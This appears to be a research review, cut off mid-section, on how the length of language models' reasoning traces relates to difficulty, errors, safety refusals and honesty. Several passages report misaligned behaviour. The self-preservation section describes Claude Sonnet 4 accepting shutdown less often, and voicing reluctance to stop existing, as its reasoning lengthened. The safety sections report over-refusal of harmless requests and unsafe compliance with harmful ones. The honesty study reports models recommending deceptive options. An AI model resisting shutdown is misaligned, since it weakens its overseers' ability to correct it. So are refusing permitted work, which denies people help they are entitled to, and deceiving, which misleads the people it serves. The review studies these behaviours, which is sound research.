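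Traces were also longer when the two posts contained different but similarly offensive slurs. Grok 4 wrote more than ten times as much when comparing a homophobic post with a racist one as when comparing a racist post with one that had no slur. People took 26% longer on the first comparison than on the second.

Davidson suggests that the models may overthink hard pairs, whereas people stop once a choice is good enough, but adds that these measures cannot show whether the extra reasoning was unnecessary. The human times also include non-decision time, such as reading two posts and clicking, which may explain part of the gap. If those steps took a hypothetical 8 of the typical 11.4 seconds, a 31% increase in total time, about 3.5 seconds, would double the time people spent choosing.

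Three people coded 200 summaries of Gemini's traces by which features were mentioned. The topic appeared in 95% of summaries when the slurs matched and in 78% when they differed. Likes and replies also appeared more often in matched pairs, and in one case 26 likes and an agreeing reply were given as a sign of greater harm. So the longer traces were not only repetition. But Google provides only summaries of the traces, and Davidson allows that the reasons in them may be after-the-fact rationalizations.

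### Why grouping raises the correlation

In the table, trace length correlates weakly with human time for single decisions, at between 0.15 and 0.19. The correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the pairs that shared the same two slurs, which gave 28 groups of about 967 pairs each.

The reason is that one person's time on one pair depends on much more than the pair's difficulty. The person may have read slowly or looked away. These influences differ from one decision to the next, so they mostly cancel out in an average, while the difficulty that a group has in common remains. If difficulty accounts for a share s of the variation in single measurements, its share of the variation in averages of n measurements is

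ns / (ns + 1 − s).

The correlation between two sets of averages is then

c × √(share for people × share for the model),

where c is how closely difficulty for people matches difficulty for the model. Suppose that difficulty accounts for 5% of the variation in single human times, which is roughly what the consistency of Davidson's human averages implies. Suppose also that it accounts for 50% of the variation in single traces and that c is 0.9, both of which are invented figures.

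| Pairs in each group | Share for people | Share for the model | Correlation in the example | Correlation Davidson found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| About 6 | 24% | 86% | 0.41 | 0.35 to 0.41 |
| About 64 | 77% | 98% | 0.78 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| About 967 | 98% | 99.9% | 0.89 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

The match between people and the model is the same in every row of the example. Only the amount of noise changes.

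Averaging alone does not produce a high correlation. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, because the differences between hard and easy pairs averaged out along with the noise. The grouped result also does not depend only on the contrast between matching and different slurs, since the correlations were still between 0.72 and 0.88 among the 21 combinations of two different slurs.

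The correlation for single decisions, 0.15 to 0.19, is the relevant one for someone looking at one trace. If trace lengths and human times both followed bell curves on a logarithmic scale, this correlation would mean that a longer-than-average trace goes with a slower-than-average human decision about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For group averages, the figure would be between 82% and 88%.

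The 55% slightly understates the models' performance, because most of the noise is in the human response times. Davidson estimates that even a predictor that captured the main effect of every feature varied in the posts would correlate at only about 0.26 with single human times. In the invented example, one trace's length correlates at 0.64 with the average human time for its kind of pair, much higher than 0.14. The length of a single trace can therefore be a fair guide to a case's difficulty even if it predicts one person's response time badly.

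Trace length is still a noisy guide. Whether the slurs matched explained 13% to 24% of the variation in trace length (on a logarithmic scale), and for four of the models this figure also includes the effect of input length. The rest came from other sources, such as other features of the posts or randomness in what the model wrote.

De Varda and colleagues also averaged human times over the people who solved each problem when calculating their within-task correlations, which Davidson gives as 0.34 to 0.89. These correlations would presumably have been lower with one person's time per problem. A grouped correlation applies to differences between kinds of cases, not to differences between two traces for the same request, as in the Wi-Fi example.

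### A dual-process conclusion and its revision

The first version of Davidson's paper, from August 2025, covered three models and found the same basic pattern. It concluded that models, much like people, switch from fast heuristics to slower deliberation when a decision requires it. It described this as consistent with dual-process theories.

The November 2026 version tests six models, twice as many as before. The trace lengths of most models cluster around two values, one short and one long. A statistical test rejected a single peak for five of the six models, with Gemini the exception (p = 0.08). Davidson now makes a weaker claim for two processes than in the earlier version, because a single process applied to a mix of easy and hard pairs could also produce two peaks. The difference between short and long traces may reflect separate processes or just different positions on a continuum.

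The more cautious conclusion is right, because the number of peaks is poor evidence for or against two systems. The same test found no sign of two peaks in the human times, even though dual-process theory is about people. If two peaks were the mark of two systems, the models would fit the theory better than people do. The human result does not refute the theory, since the time people spend reading and clicking could blur two peaks into one.

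### Sending hard cases to human reviewers

Davidson proposes using trace length to pick out cases for human review, and the data give this some support. Among the fifth of pairs with the shortest traces, models chose the same post as the human participant between 75% and 95% of the time. Among the fifth with the longest traces, they agreed between 51% and 63% of the time, which is not much better than chance. With 1,000 pairs, a platform that sent the longest 200 to human reviewers would find between 74 and 98 disagreements, compared with between 10 and 50 if it sent the shortest 200.

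A disagreement is not necessarily a mistake by the model, because only one person judged each pair and the task had no right answer. Davidson therefore warns against concluding that longer reasoning leads to worse choices. This caveat matters little for deciding where to spend reviewers' time. A platform often doesn't know in advance which posts are hard to judge, and it can collect trace length at no extra cost. The correlation is much stronger for kinds of cases than for single cases, so the best use may be to find topics or types of request that regularly produce long traces and write clearer rules for them.

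Reviewers who read only long traces could miss some errors. A model may comply with a disguised harmful request after a short trace because it mistakes the request for an ordinary, easy one. Reviewers would also need to read a random sample of short traces to catch such errors.

Davidson's task also differs from a decision to refuse or comply. The models compared two posts by other people, with instructions to answer with a single letter and never refuse. Nobody asked them to do anything harmful. Content moderators usually judge one post at a time, and Davidson notes that the pattern may not hold for single posts.

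Even if trace length does track difficulty, models may still reach their decisions in very different ways. Wang points out that two opposite rules for when to stop reasoning can produce the same correlation with difficulty. For example, suppose two hypothetical models solve every easy problem in 100 tokens and half of the hard ones. One gives up early when it isn't making progress, so on hard problems it writes 400 tokens when it succeeds and 200 when it fails. The other keeps trying, so it writes 200 when it succeeds and 400 when it fails. Both average 300 tokens on hard problems, so a researcher who compares only the averages for easy and hard problems could not tell them apart.

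## Trace length when the decision is right and when it is wrong

Comparing trace lengths for right and wrong answers can show whether a model gives up early or keeps going on the problems it fails, which an overall average can hide. The drift-diffusion model allows errors to be fast or slow, so researchers need data to find out which kind reasoning models make.

A simple comparison is misleading, because hard problems produce both longer traces and more errors.

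### Successes and failures on the same problems

Wang dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same problem, using the data that de Varda and colleagues had released on people and reasoning models. The main regression is

log t = α + βc + β′(c × M) + δ + γ + noise.

Here t is the time a person took or the number of tokens in a model's trace, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for models and 0 for people. Each problem has its own γ, which accounts for whatever makes that problem slow for everyone, and each model has its own δ, which accounts for its general wordiness. β measures how much longer people take when they get a given problem right than when they get it wrong, and β′ measures how much models differ from people in this respect.

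| Task | People: successes compared with failures | Models: successes compared with failures | β′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter | −0.66 |
| Intuitive problems | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
| Relational problems | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

The percentages come from separate regressions for people and for models, and β′ comes from the joint one.

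The visual puzzles, which are ARC puzzles with colored grids, provide the largest sample of model attempts (1,637), alongside 4,091 human attempts. People spent less time on failures than on successes, while models produced longer traces when they failed. The ratio of time or trace length on successes to that on failures was about half as large for models as for people (β′ = −0.66 log units, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50).

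Some people who failed had given up. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. The number of edits accounted for about half of the extra time that people spent on successful attempts. Failed model traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length on the visual puzzles, and more repeated phrases on the relational problems.

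In the raw data for the visual puzzles, a typical failed trace was about 2.2 times as long as a typical successful one. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, the ratio was only about 1.3. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to arise because the models failed more often on puzzles that led to longer traces.

The intuitive problems, which ask for physical and social inferences from short stories, gave results in the same directions, while the relational problems did not. On those, when Wang analyzed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. But in the joint regression, which covered only the 58 problems that both groups had attempted, the models' successful traces were 39% shorter than their failed ones.

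The reversal happens because the joint regression estimates each problem's γ mostly from people, who supplied nearly all of its 13,888 observations. If a problem is easy for people but hard for models, the models will write long traces on it and often fail, and a γ based on human times will not adjust for that difficulty. The joint result may therefore partly reflect differences in what people and models find hard. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few problems could change the result. People supplied 71% of the observations on the visual puzzles too, so the models' separate result (24% shorter) is a safer guide to their behavior than the −0.66.

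A more basic limit is that each model attempted each problem only once, and the regression for models compares different models on the same puzzle. If QwQ-32B writes an unusually long trace on one puzzle and fails, while DeepSeek-R1 solves it with a short one, the puzzle may have been unusually hard for QwQ-32B. This wouldn't show that QwQ-32B's longer attempts at the puzzle fail more often than its shorter ones. The models also failed 85% of their attempts at the visual puzzles, so the result depends on 247 successes.

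The choice of models can even determine whether wrong traces are shorter or longer than right ones. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, asked language models whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. On formulas that Llama3-8B got wrong and Qwen3-14B got right, Llama3-8B's traces averaged 3,294 characters and Qwen3-14B's averaged 7,936. On formulas that Llama3-8B got wrong and Llama3-70B got right, Llama3-8B's traces averaged 3,555 characters and Llama3-70B's averaged 2,284. Llama3-8B's traces were about the same length in both comparisons, so the difference reversed mainly because Qwen3-14B's traces were much longer than Llama3-70B's.

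### From the shortest traces to the longest

Studying one model at a time avoids this problem. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models each attempt 150 competition mathematics problems three times. They sorted each model's 450 attempts by length into ten equal-sized groups.

| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
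|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 93% (third and fourth) | 62% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 91% (third) | 51% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 93% (fourth) | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 100% (second) | 69% | 84% |

DeepSeek-R1 was right on more than 90% of its fairly short attempts but on fewer than half of its longest. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an unusually long trace is a sign of difficulty in DeepSeek-R1 and in R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's traces. They think long traces in QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking are mostly a matter of style.

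Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy falls from 100% to 69% as traces get longer, then recovers in the longest tenth, though the paper describes it as essentially flat. With 45 attempts in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain a fall that large. Longer traces seem to go with more errors in this model, except in the longest tenth.

The researchers' limit of 8,192 tokens may explain the collapse at the end of DeepSeek-R1's range. DeepSeek-R1's longest attempts averaged 4,525 words, and mathematical text often needs well over one token per word, so some of its wrong answers could be attempts that hit the limit before reaching an answer. The limit apparently did not apply in the same way to Qwen3-30B-Thinking, whose longest attempts averaged 8,898 words, too many to fit within it.

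These groups also mix easy and hard problems, so the table does not show that long attempts go wrong because they are long. The cause matters less if the goal is only to catch errors. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tested a rule that sends a question to a human expert when the model's output is unusually long, using 500 mathematics questions of the highest difficulty level. Qwen3-235B made 14 errors, a rate of about 3%. Around 10 of these were among its 38 longest outputs, where chance alone would put one. Sending those 38 questions (7.5%) to the expert left an error rate of about 1% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when a fifth of the questions went to the expert.

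Removing the longest outputs did not raise the overall accuracy of OpenAI's o3. Its accuracy also fell on those outputs, but less steeply. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's methods for optimizing the reasoning process weakened the link between length and error. The data include only 19 errors by o3, so a modest link could have gone undetected. But in Davidson's content moderation experiment, o3 wrote about twice as much on hard pairs of posts as on easy ones. The length of a model's traces may therefore track difficulty on one task but be of little use for finding its errors on another.

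Zellinger and Thomson also warn against concluding that longer reasoning causes errors. They point out that the sickest hospital patients get the strongest medicine, so a naive analysis would suggest that the medicine kills people.

### Repeated attempts at the same question

To separate length from difficulty properly, researchers need many attempts by one model at the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 per question in *The Hot Mess of AI*. For GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they split each model's attempts at each question by whether the trace was longer or shorter than the median for that question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

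With the model and the question fixed, the two halves were about equally accurate, so length was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. This comparison, which Wang could not make, suggests that long attempts fail more often mainly because the questions are harder.

The errors differed, however. Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance, which is the spread of its answers around that average. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", and it was substantially higher for the longer traces.

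In an invented example, a model answers a four-option question correctly in 40% of its short attempts and 40% of its long ones. Its errors are all the same wrong option in the short attempts, but are spread evenly over the three wrong options in the long ones. The total squared error is 1.2 in both cases (squared error is one of several versions the researchers tried, with similar results). Variance accounts for 0.48 of the 1.2 in the short attempts and 0.72 in the long ones, so incoherence rises from 40% to 60% while accuracy stays the same.

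The researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, so some of the variation in length may come from the prompts. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The pattern therefore does not mean that asking for more reasoning makes errors less consistent.

They also tested safety, using questions about advanced AI risk from an existing test set called Model-Written Evals. Questions that drew longer reasoning also drew less consistent answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to one question about being disconnected. For these questions, though, they compared long-reasoning questions with short-reasoning ones and did not compare longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the results don't separate the effect of reasoning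 length from the effect of the questions themselves.

The result from GPQA cannot carry over directly to refusing and complying. A model's wrong answers to a four-option question can vary among three options, but a model that should refuse can only go wrong by complying. On a single request with two possible decisions, incoherence exactly equals the share of right decisions, so it gives no information beyond accuracy. Over a set of requests, it can still distinguish models with the same accuracy. For example, suppose a model refuses half the time overall across ten harmful requests. If it always refuses the same five and always complies with the other five, its incoherence is zero. If it refuses each of the ten in half of its attempts, its incoherence is 50%, and anyone who asks a few times will probably get a harmful answer to any of them.

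### Deliberative traces and safety decisions

The most detailed evidence on safety decisions comes from *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that sorts traces by their reasoning, not their length. It tested 18 models on harmful requests and on harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. Its main measure is safety calibration, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful requests, the third-highest rate among 17 models, but it also refused 49% of harmless ones, which left it second from last on calibration.

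The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort 2,844 reasoning traces into three kinds. A deliberative trace presents the choice between refusing and complying as open and contains reasoning about it. An assessment-only trace contains an evaluation of the request but presents the decision as obvious. A minimal trace contains little or no reasoning about safety.

| Kind of trace | Share of traces | Right on harmful requests | Right on harmless requests | Calibration |
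|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 61% | 81% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Assessment-only | 18% | 61% | 97% | 0.58 |
| Minimal | 21% | 59% | 89% | 0.48 |

The submission calls assessment-only reasoning a red flag because 39% of harmful requests with such traces ended in unsafe compliance. That is a serious failure rate, but the last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that refusals separated harmful requests from harmless ones hardly any better when traces were deliberative. Deliberative traces ended in refusal more often than assessment-only traces did, by 20 percentage points on harmful requests and 16 points on harmless ones. In drift-diffusion terms, this looks more like a starting point closer to refusal than like better evidence. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to help with a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one.

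To check whether the requests themselves explained the pattern, the researchers found 297 requests that had produced a deliberative trace from one model and an assessment-only trace from another. The pattern persisted, and they attribute it to the style of reasoning. But the paired traces came from different models, which may differ in how readily they refuse. The researchers also report the pattern within individual models, but those comparisons are between traces for different requests. A request that looks suspicious to a model could lead it both to write about the dilemma and to refuse, even if the writing did not influence the refusal. Like Wang's data, these data do not include repeated attempts by one model at the same request.

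Frequent deliberation did not make a model well calibrated. DeepSeek-R1 wrote deliberative traces 68% of the time and scored 0.71, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking wrote them 85% of the time and scored 0.43, the lowest of the 17 models. A version of Qwen3-235B that answers without a trace did better than the thinking version on both harmful requests (95% right versus 89%) and harmless ones (69% versus 54%). In 103 cases the thinking version was wrong and the other was right, and the thinking version had deliberated in 81 of them. This is some evidence that reasoning can lead a model to a worse decision, although the two versions probably also differ in their training.

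The submission contains one direct comparison of length. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a model that learned by imitating R1's traces. Its own traces were about a third longer than R1's (4,729 characters on average against 3,533), but its decisions were no safer. Both models refused 8% of harmless requests, but R1-Distill refused only 65% of harmful ones, against 85% for R1. Its calibration was 0.57, against 0.77 for R1 in the same comparison. The researchers credit R1's advantage to reinforcement learning, which rewarded R1 for good decisions, whereas R1-Distill only copied the text. R1 is also about 20 times larger, which could explain part of the gap.

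### An attempt to suppress the reasoning

To see whether the reasoning affected the decisions at all, the researchers also told seven reasoning models to answer without step-by-step reasoning and measured calibration again.

| Model | Stopped writing a trace? | Calibration before | Calibration after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Yes | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 0.77 | 0.55 |
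| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | No | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| QwQ-32B | No | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the instruction and stopped writing traces. Because o4-mini's calibration fell, the submission cautiously suggests that this model depends on its reasoning at the time of the decision, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash does not. But four of the five models that ignored the instruction and kept writing traces lost about as much calibration as o4-mini, or more. The instruction itself may therefore have changed how the models handled the requests, perhaps by making them more likely to answer directly. It may also have shortened the traces of the models that kept writing them, but the submission reports only whether each model complied. So the experiment provides little evidence about what reasoning contributes, and o4-mini's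 drop could plausibly be due to the missing trace, the instruction itself, or both.

### Why the kind of reasoning is not a measure of length

The definitions do not require deliberative traces to be long, and *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* does not report the length of each kind of trace. The 60-token Wi-Fi trace treats refusal as obvious, so it would probably count as assessment-only. Another sentence about whether the person might share the network and have forgotten the password could make it deliberative at 90 tokens. A model can also decide in one line that a request is harmless and then use 1,000 tokens to draft the answer, which makes the trace long without adding any deliberation about safety.

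Labeling a trace as deliberative also doesn't show that the deliberation affected the decision. Ri and colleagues found that when the reasoning in a trace appears to shift on whether to refuse, the final decision seldom changes with it.

### Trace length by safety outcome

A direct test of whether unsafe decisions follow shorter or longer reasoning would report trace length separately for correct refusals, unsafe compliance, over-refusals and correct compliance. No published study seems to do this, though two come fairly close.

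*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports average trace lengths by topic for a model trained to adapt its reasoning to the request. The model wrote about 290 tokens on requests for hate speech, 306 on requests for help with crimes and 372 on topics that are only potentially inappropriate. This fits the link between length and difficulty, since the harm is clearest in the hate speech requests, but the averages combine refusals with compliance.

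In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models and found that models with longer and denser responses tended to give less dangerous answers (a correlation of −0.53). Their measure of length covers the whole response, including the final answer. The correlation also compares averages for each model, so it does not show whether any one model writes more when it refuses than when it complies.

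Researchers already collect the kind of data that could fill this gap. Ri and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The model complied with about 87% of the harmful prompts and refused 6% of the harmless ones, or roughly 2,170 cases of unsafe compliance, 330 correct refusals and 170 over-refusals. For one test, they also sampled 32 answers to each prompt. When the model refused in some answers and complied in others, a researcher could compare the lengths of the two kinds of trace for the same model and prompt.

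Such a comparison could still mislead, because a model that is going to comply has more to write. If someone asks for a phishing email, the trace before a compliant answer may include a plan and a draft, while the trace before a refusal needs neither. Unsafe compliance would then come with longer traces than correct refusals even if the model had decided to comply in its first sentence, and the extra length would look like reasoning that led to that decision. Comparing unsafe compliance with correct compliance on a similar task, such as an ordinary marketing email, would remove much of this difference, since both traces would include drafting. A researcher could also count only the tokens before the first line of the draft.

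## Experiments that lengthen, shorten or remove the reasoning

A difficult request can lead to both a long reasoning trace and an error. Researchers can control for difficulty by giving the same model the same requests under different reasoning budgets and comparing its decisions.

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, compared answers of different lengths without instructing the models about length. Across 15 models and ten reasoning tasks, they found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length that depended on the model and the task. Because the lengths were not controlled, answers longer than this may have come from harder problems. Even so, discarding answers far from the predicted best length raised accuracy by one to four percentage points in most models.

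Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine models both by setting the reasoning length and by observing how it varied naturally. To set it, they usually gave a budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt and told the model to use all of it, but for OpenAI's models they used the built-in effort levels. To observe it, they gave no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. One task used Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who has which position or property. Another used trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant mathematics inserted.

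| Task and model | With a larger budget | In longer answers, no budget named |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, nine models | Four improve, five show no clear trend | All nine get worse |
| Counting, Qwen3-32B | Improves | Gets worse |
| Counting, DeepSeek-R1 | No clear change | Gets worse (from 70% to 30% with the most distractions) |
| Counting, Claude Opus 4 | Gets worse (from nearly 100% to 85–90%) | Gets worse |

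On the puzzles, every model did worse in its longer attempts, yet a bigger reasoning budget made four of the models more accurate. Difficulty cannot explain why the longer attempts did worse, because the ranking compares answers to the same question. An attempt probably runs long because it has already gone wrong. The longest puzzle traces often contained repeated attempts to resolve contradictions.

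This is also an objection to the study's main claim, that longer reasoning can make models less accurate. A confused model may write more and also answer wrongly, without the length causing the error. This seriously weakens the evidence from observed lengths, but it weakens the evidence from budgets much less, because Gema and colleagues averaged over all the answers given under each budget, whether or not the model was confused. Confusion could explain Opus 4's drop in accuracy on the counting task only if the larger budget caused the confusion, in which case the budget would still be responsible.

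Even a perfect experiment measures the average effect of more reasoning, not how a model reached a particular decision. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests without reasoning and 90 with a large reasoning budget, and always gives the same decision to the same request under the same budget. The reasoning must have turned at least 10 compliances into refusals, and at most 20, because the model complied only 20 times without it. So 10 to 20 of the 90 refusals depended on the reasoning, and the model would have made the other 70 to 80 anyway. The experiment doesn't show which long traces belong to which group.

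### Honesty after 1 to 64 sentences

The clearest case of a model behaving better with longer reasoning concerns honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, a Google DeepMind study, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up, and had them recommend either the honest or the deceptive option. In one dilemma, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

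For the baseline, the researchers forced an immediate answer by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" right after the dilemma. In the other conditions, they told the model to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or without a set length, and then asked for a decision. They tested open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, mostly chat models not specially trained to write reasoning traces.

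When forced to answer without reasoning first, the models favored honesty about 80% of the time. Honesty became more likely in all three model families when the models had to reason first, and it generally kept rising with the number of sentences of reasoning. The researchers contrast this with experiments in which people were more honest under time pressure.

Yuan and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the models need time to build a case for honesty. They had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read reasoning traces by Gemma 3 27B and predict the decision. Half the traces led to honest recommendations and half to dishonest ones, and the researchers cut each trace just before it revealed the choice. Gemini correctly predicted 97% of the honest outcomes but only 53% of the dishonest ones, even after nearly 1,000 words of reasoning. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and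 cons.

The reader did better than chance, although Yuan and colleagues describe its 53% accuracy on dishonest traces as no better. Out of 100 honest and 100 dishonest traces, it would predict dishonesty for 53 of the dishonest ones and only 3 of the honest ones, so a prediction of dishonesty would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The result suggests that about half of the dishonest decisions came with visible warning signs and the rest followed reasoning that seemed to lead to an honest answer.

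The reader identified a larger share of the dishonest outcomes for other models (81% for Qwen3-30B and 73% for Olmo 3 7B). But the researchers could not cut these traces cleanly before the decision, so they used the first 1,000 words, and many of these excerpts may have revealed the answer.

### How length might work without argument

Something about writing a trace, other than the arguments in it, might help explain the rise in honesty. Yuan and colleagues propose that dishonest answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of a model's internal states than honest ones. In their account, each new token moves the model's state a little, so a long trace gives it more chances to leave a dishonest region and settle in an honest one.

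As a toy example, suppose a model leans toward honesty in 80% of dilemmas before it reasons. After each sentence, regardless of content, a dishonest leaning has a 10% chance of becoming honest, and an honest one has a 1% chance of becoming dishonest. The share of honest leanings rises to 81% after one sentence, 84% after four, 89% after 16 and 91% after 64. Honesty therefore increases with length even if no sentence contains an argument for it.

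The researchers supported their account by rewording the dilemmas, sampling new traces for the same dilemma, and adding random noise to the models' internal activity. In all three tests, a larger share of dishonest answers than of honest ones flipped.

However, dishonest answers would flip at a higher rate just because they are rarer. Suppose a model gives 80 honest and 20 dishonest answers, and the researchers sample all 100 again. The new set should also contain about 80 honest answers, so if 8 dishonest answers became honest, about 8 honest ones must have become dishonest. The flip rate is then 40% for dishonest answers and 10% for honest ones, simply because the model usually recommends honesty. The same arithmetic applies to rewording and noise if they leave the overall rate of honesty unchanged. The results would show that dishonesty is especially fragile only if the dishonest flip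 rate divided by the honest flip rate exceeded the ratio of honest to dishonest answers.

Another of their tests doesn't have this problem. The researchers took pairs of traces that led to the same recommendation and moved in small steps from the internal state at the end of one to the state at the end of the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the recommendation held along the whole path for all 192 honest pairs but for only 161 of the 192 dishonest pairs. The difference was larger in Olmo 3 7B, where it held for all 294 honest pairs but for only 146 of the 294 dishonest ones. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, it held for every pair of both kinds until the researchers added noise. So there is decent evidence that dishonest regions are less stable in some models, but not that these regions cause the effect of length.

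Yuan and colleagues also found that reasoning made different models honest on different dilemmas. For each pair of models, they divided the number of dilemmas on which reasoning turned both from dishonest to honest by the number on which it turned at least one. The average overlap was 0.17. At that level, if reasoning turned each of two models honest on 100 dilemmas, only about 29 of those dilemmas would be the same. The researchers see this as a sign that the effect depends on each model's internal quirks rather than on what the dilemmas are about. It could also mean that different models find different dilemmas to be close calls.

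Several of the study's results are evidence against length as the cause. When reasoning changed the answer, models had often switched to honesty as soon as they were told to reason, before writing any reasoning, so the instruction itself must have changed those answers. Comparing forced answers with reasoned ones therefore mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the text, and comparing 1 sentence with 64 is a better test of the effect of length. In Gemini 3 Flash, which has built-in effort settings, reasoning increased honesty, but the choice between low, medium and high made a negligible difference. Noise had almost no effect on forced answers, where the researchers applied it only once. They suggest that noise has to build up over many tokens before it can change a dishonest answer.

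Part of the gain in honesty may also come from the order of the options. The models tended to pick whichever option came last, and longer reasoning generally weakened this tendency. Consistent with this, honesty rose more when the dishonest option was last. But it also rose in nearly every case when the honest option was last, so the order can't explain the whole gain.

The most direct way to separate length from content is to keep the length and replace the text. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, did this with science and general knowledge questions. When they gave a model reasoning of the same length from a different question, its accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower than with its own reasoning, so the content matters on those questions. The same swap on moral dilemmas would show how much 64 sentences of unrelated reasoning increase a model's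 honesty.

### Self-preservation and rule-breaking

More reasoning does not always push a model toward the answers its developers want. Gema and colleagues also gave their nine models 15 sets of questions about advanced AI risk. One set of 953 questions tests whether a model objects to being shut down. A typical question asks whether the model is okay with its developers unplugging it now that they have built a better assistant.

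Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown less often as its reasoning got longer, falling from 60% of its answers to 47%. OpenAI's o3 accepted it slightly more often, rising from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 71–72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote about being reluctant to stop existing, while questioning whether the reluctance was real or simulated.

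The researchers focused on this set because its trends were the clearest, and most other combinations of model and question set were flat or noisy. Some of the 135 combinations would show a trend by luck, but a 13-point fall over 953 questions is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. It is less clear what the fall implies about Sonnet 4's behavior, because these are multiple-choice answers about how the model feels. A model that flatly denies having preferences in a short answer does not necessarily have a safer disposition than one that explores the question at length.

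The prompts also differed in more than the budget. In the condition without reasoning, the researchers turned Sonnet 4's thinking off and told it "Don't think." In the others, they combined the budget with keywords that ran from "think" to "ultrathink" and added "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". An order to examine a question exhaustively could make a model more introspective even if its trace grew no longer. (Switching the reasoning off is at least more reliable than asking, since most of the models in an earlier experiment ignored an instruction not to reason.)

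Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used newer models and kept the wording of the task constant. They adapted a study in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. If an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes violates the letter of the rule but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet violates its purpose but not its letter.

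In the human study, some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Breaking the letter of a rule made people about 48 percentage points more likely to see a violation under time pressure, and 66 points more likely after the delay. The effect of breaking the rule's purpose fell from 39 points to 24. People who waited therefore judged more by the text, but they also had to write a short justification, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

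Nunes and colleagues varied the effort setting because language models have no equivalent of a 15-second wait. They removed every mention of time from the task and ran it 60 times at each setting (low, medium and high) on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each run covered eight cases.

Effort made no detectable difference in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B identified more violations at low effort than at medium or high. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the letter of the rule fell from 79 points at low effort to 76 at medium and 69 at high, so the model relied less on the text with more effort, whereas people relied on the text more after waiting. The evidence for the change in Sonnet 5 is not strong (p = 0.027, in one of five models). But since the test detected a 10-point shift there, it would probably have detected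 a shift as large as the 18 points found in people if one had occurred in the other models.

Nunes and colleagues conclude that most of the models apply rules fluently, without needing to deliberate at length. The models judged whether a visitor broke a house rule, which resembles judging whether a request breaks a company's policy, but they had no harmful request to refuse. These models were all available by early July 2026, and no published experiment seems to control how long models released since then reason before making a safety decision.

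### Did the settings change the length?

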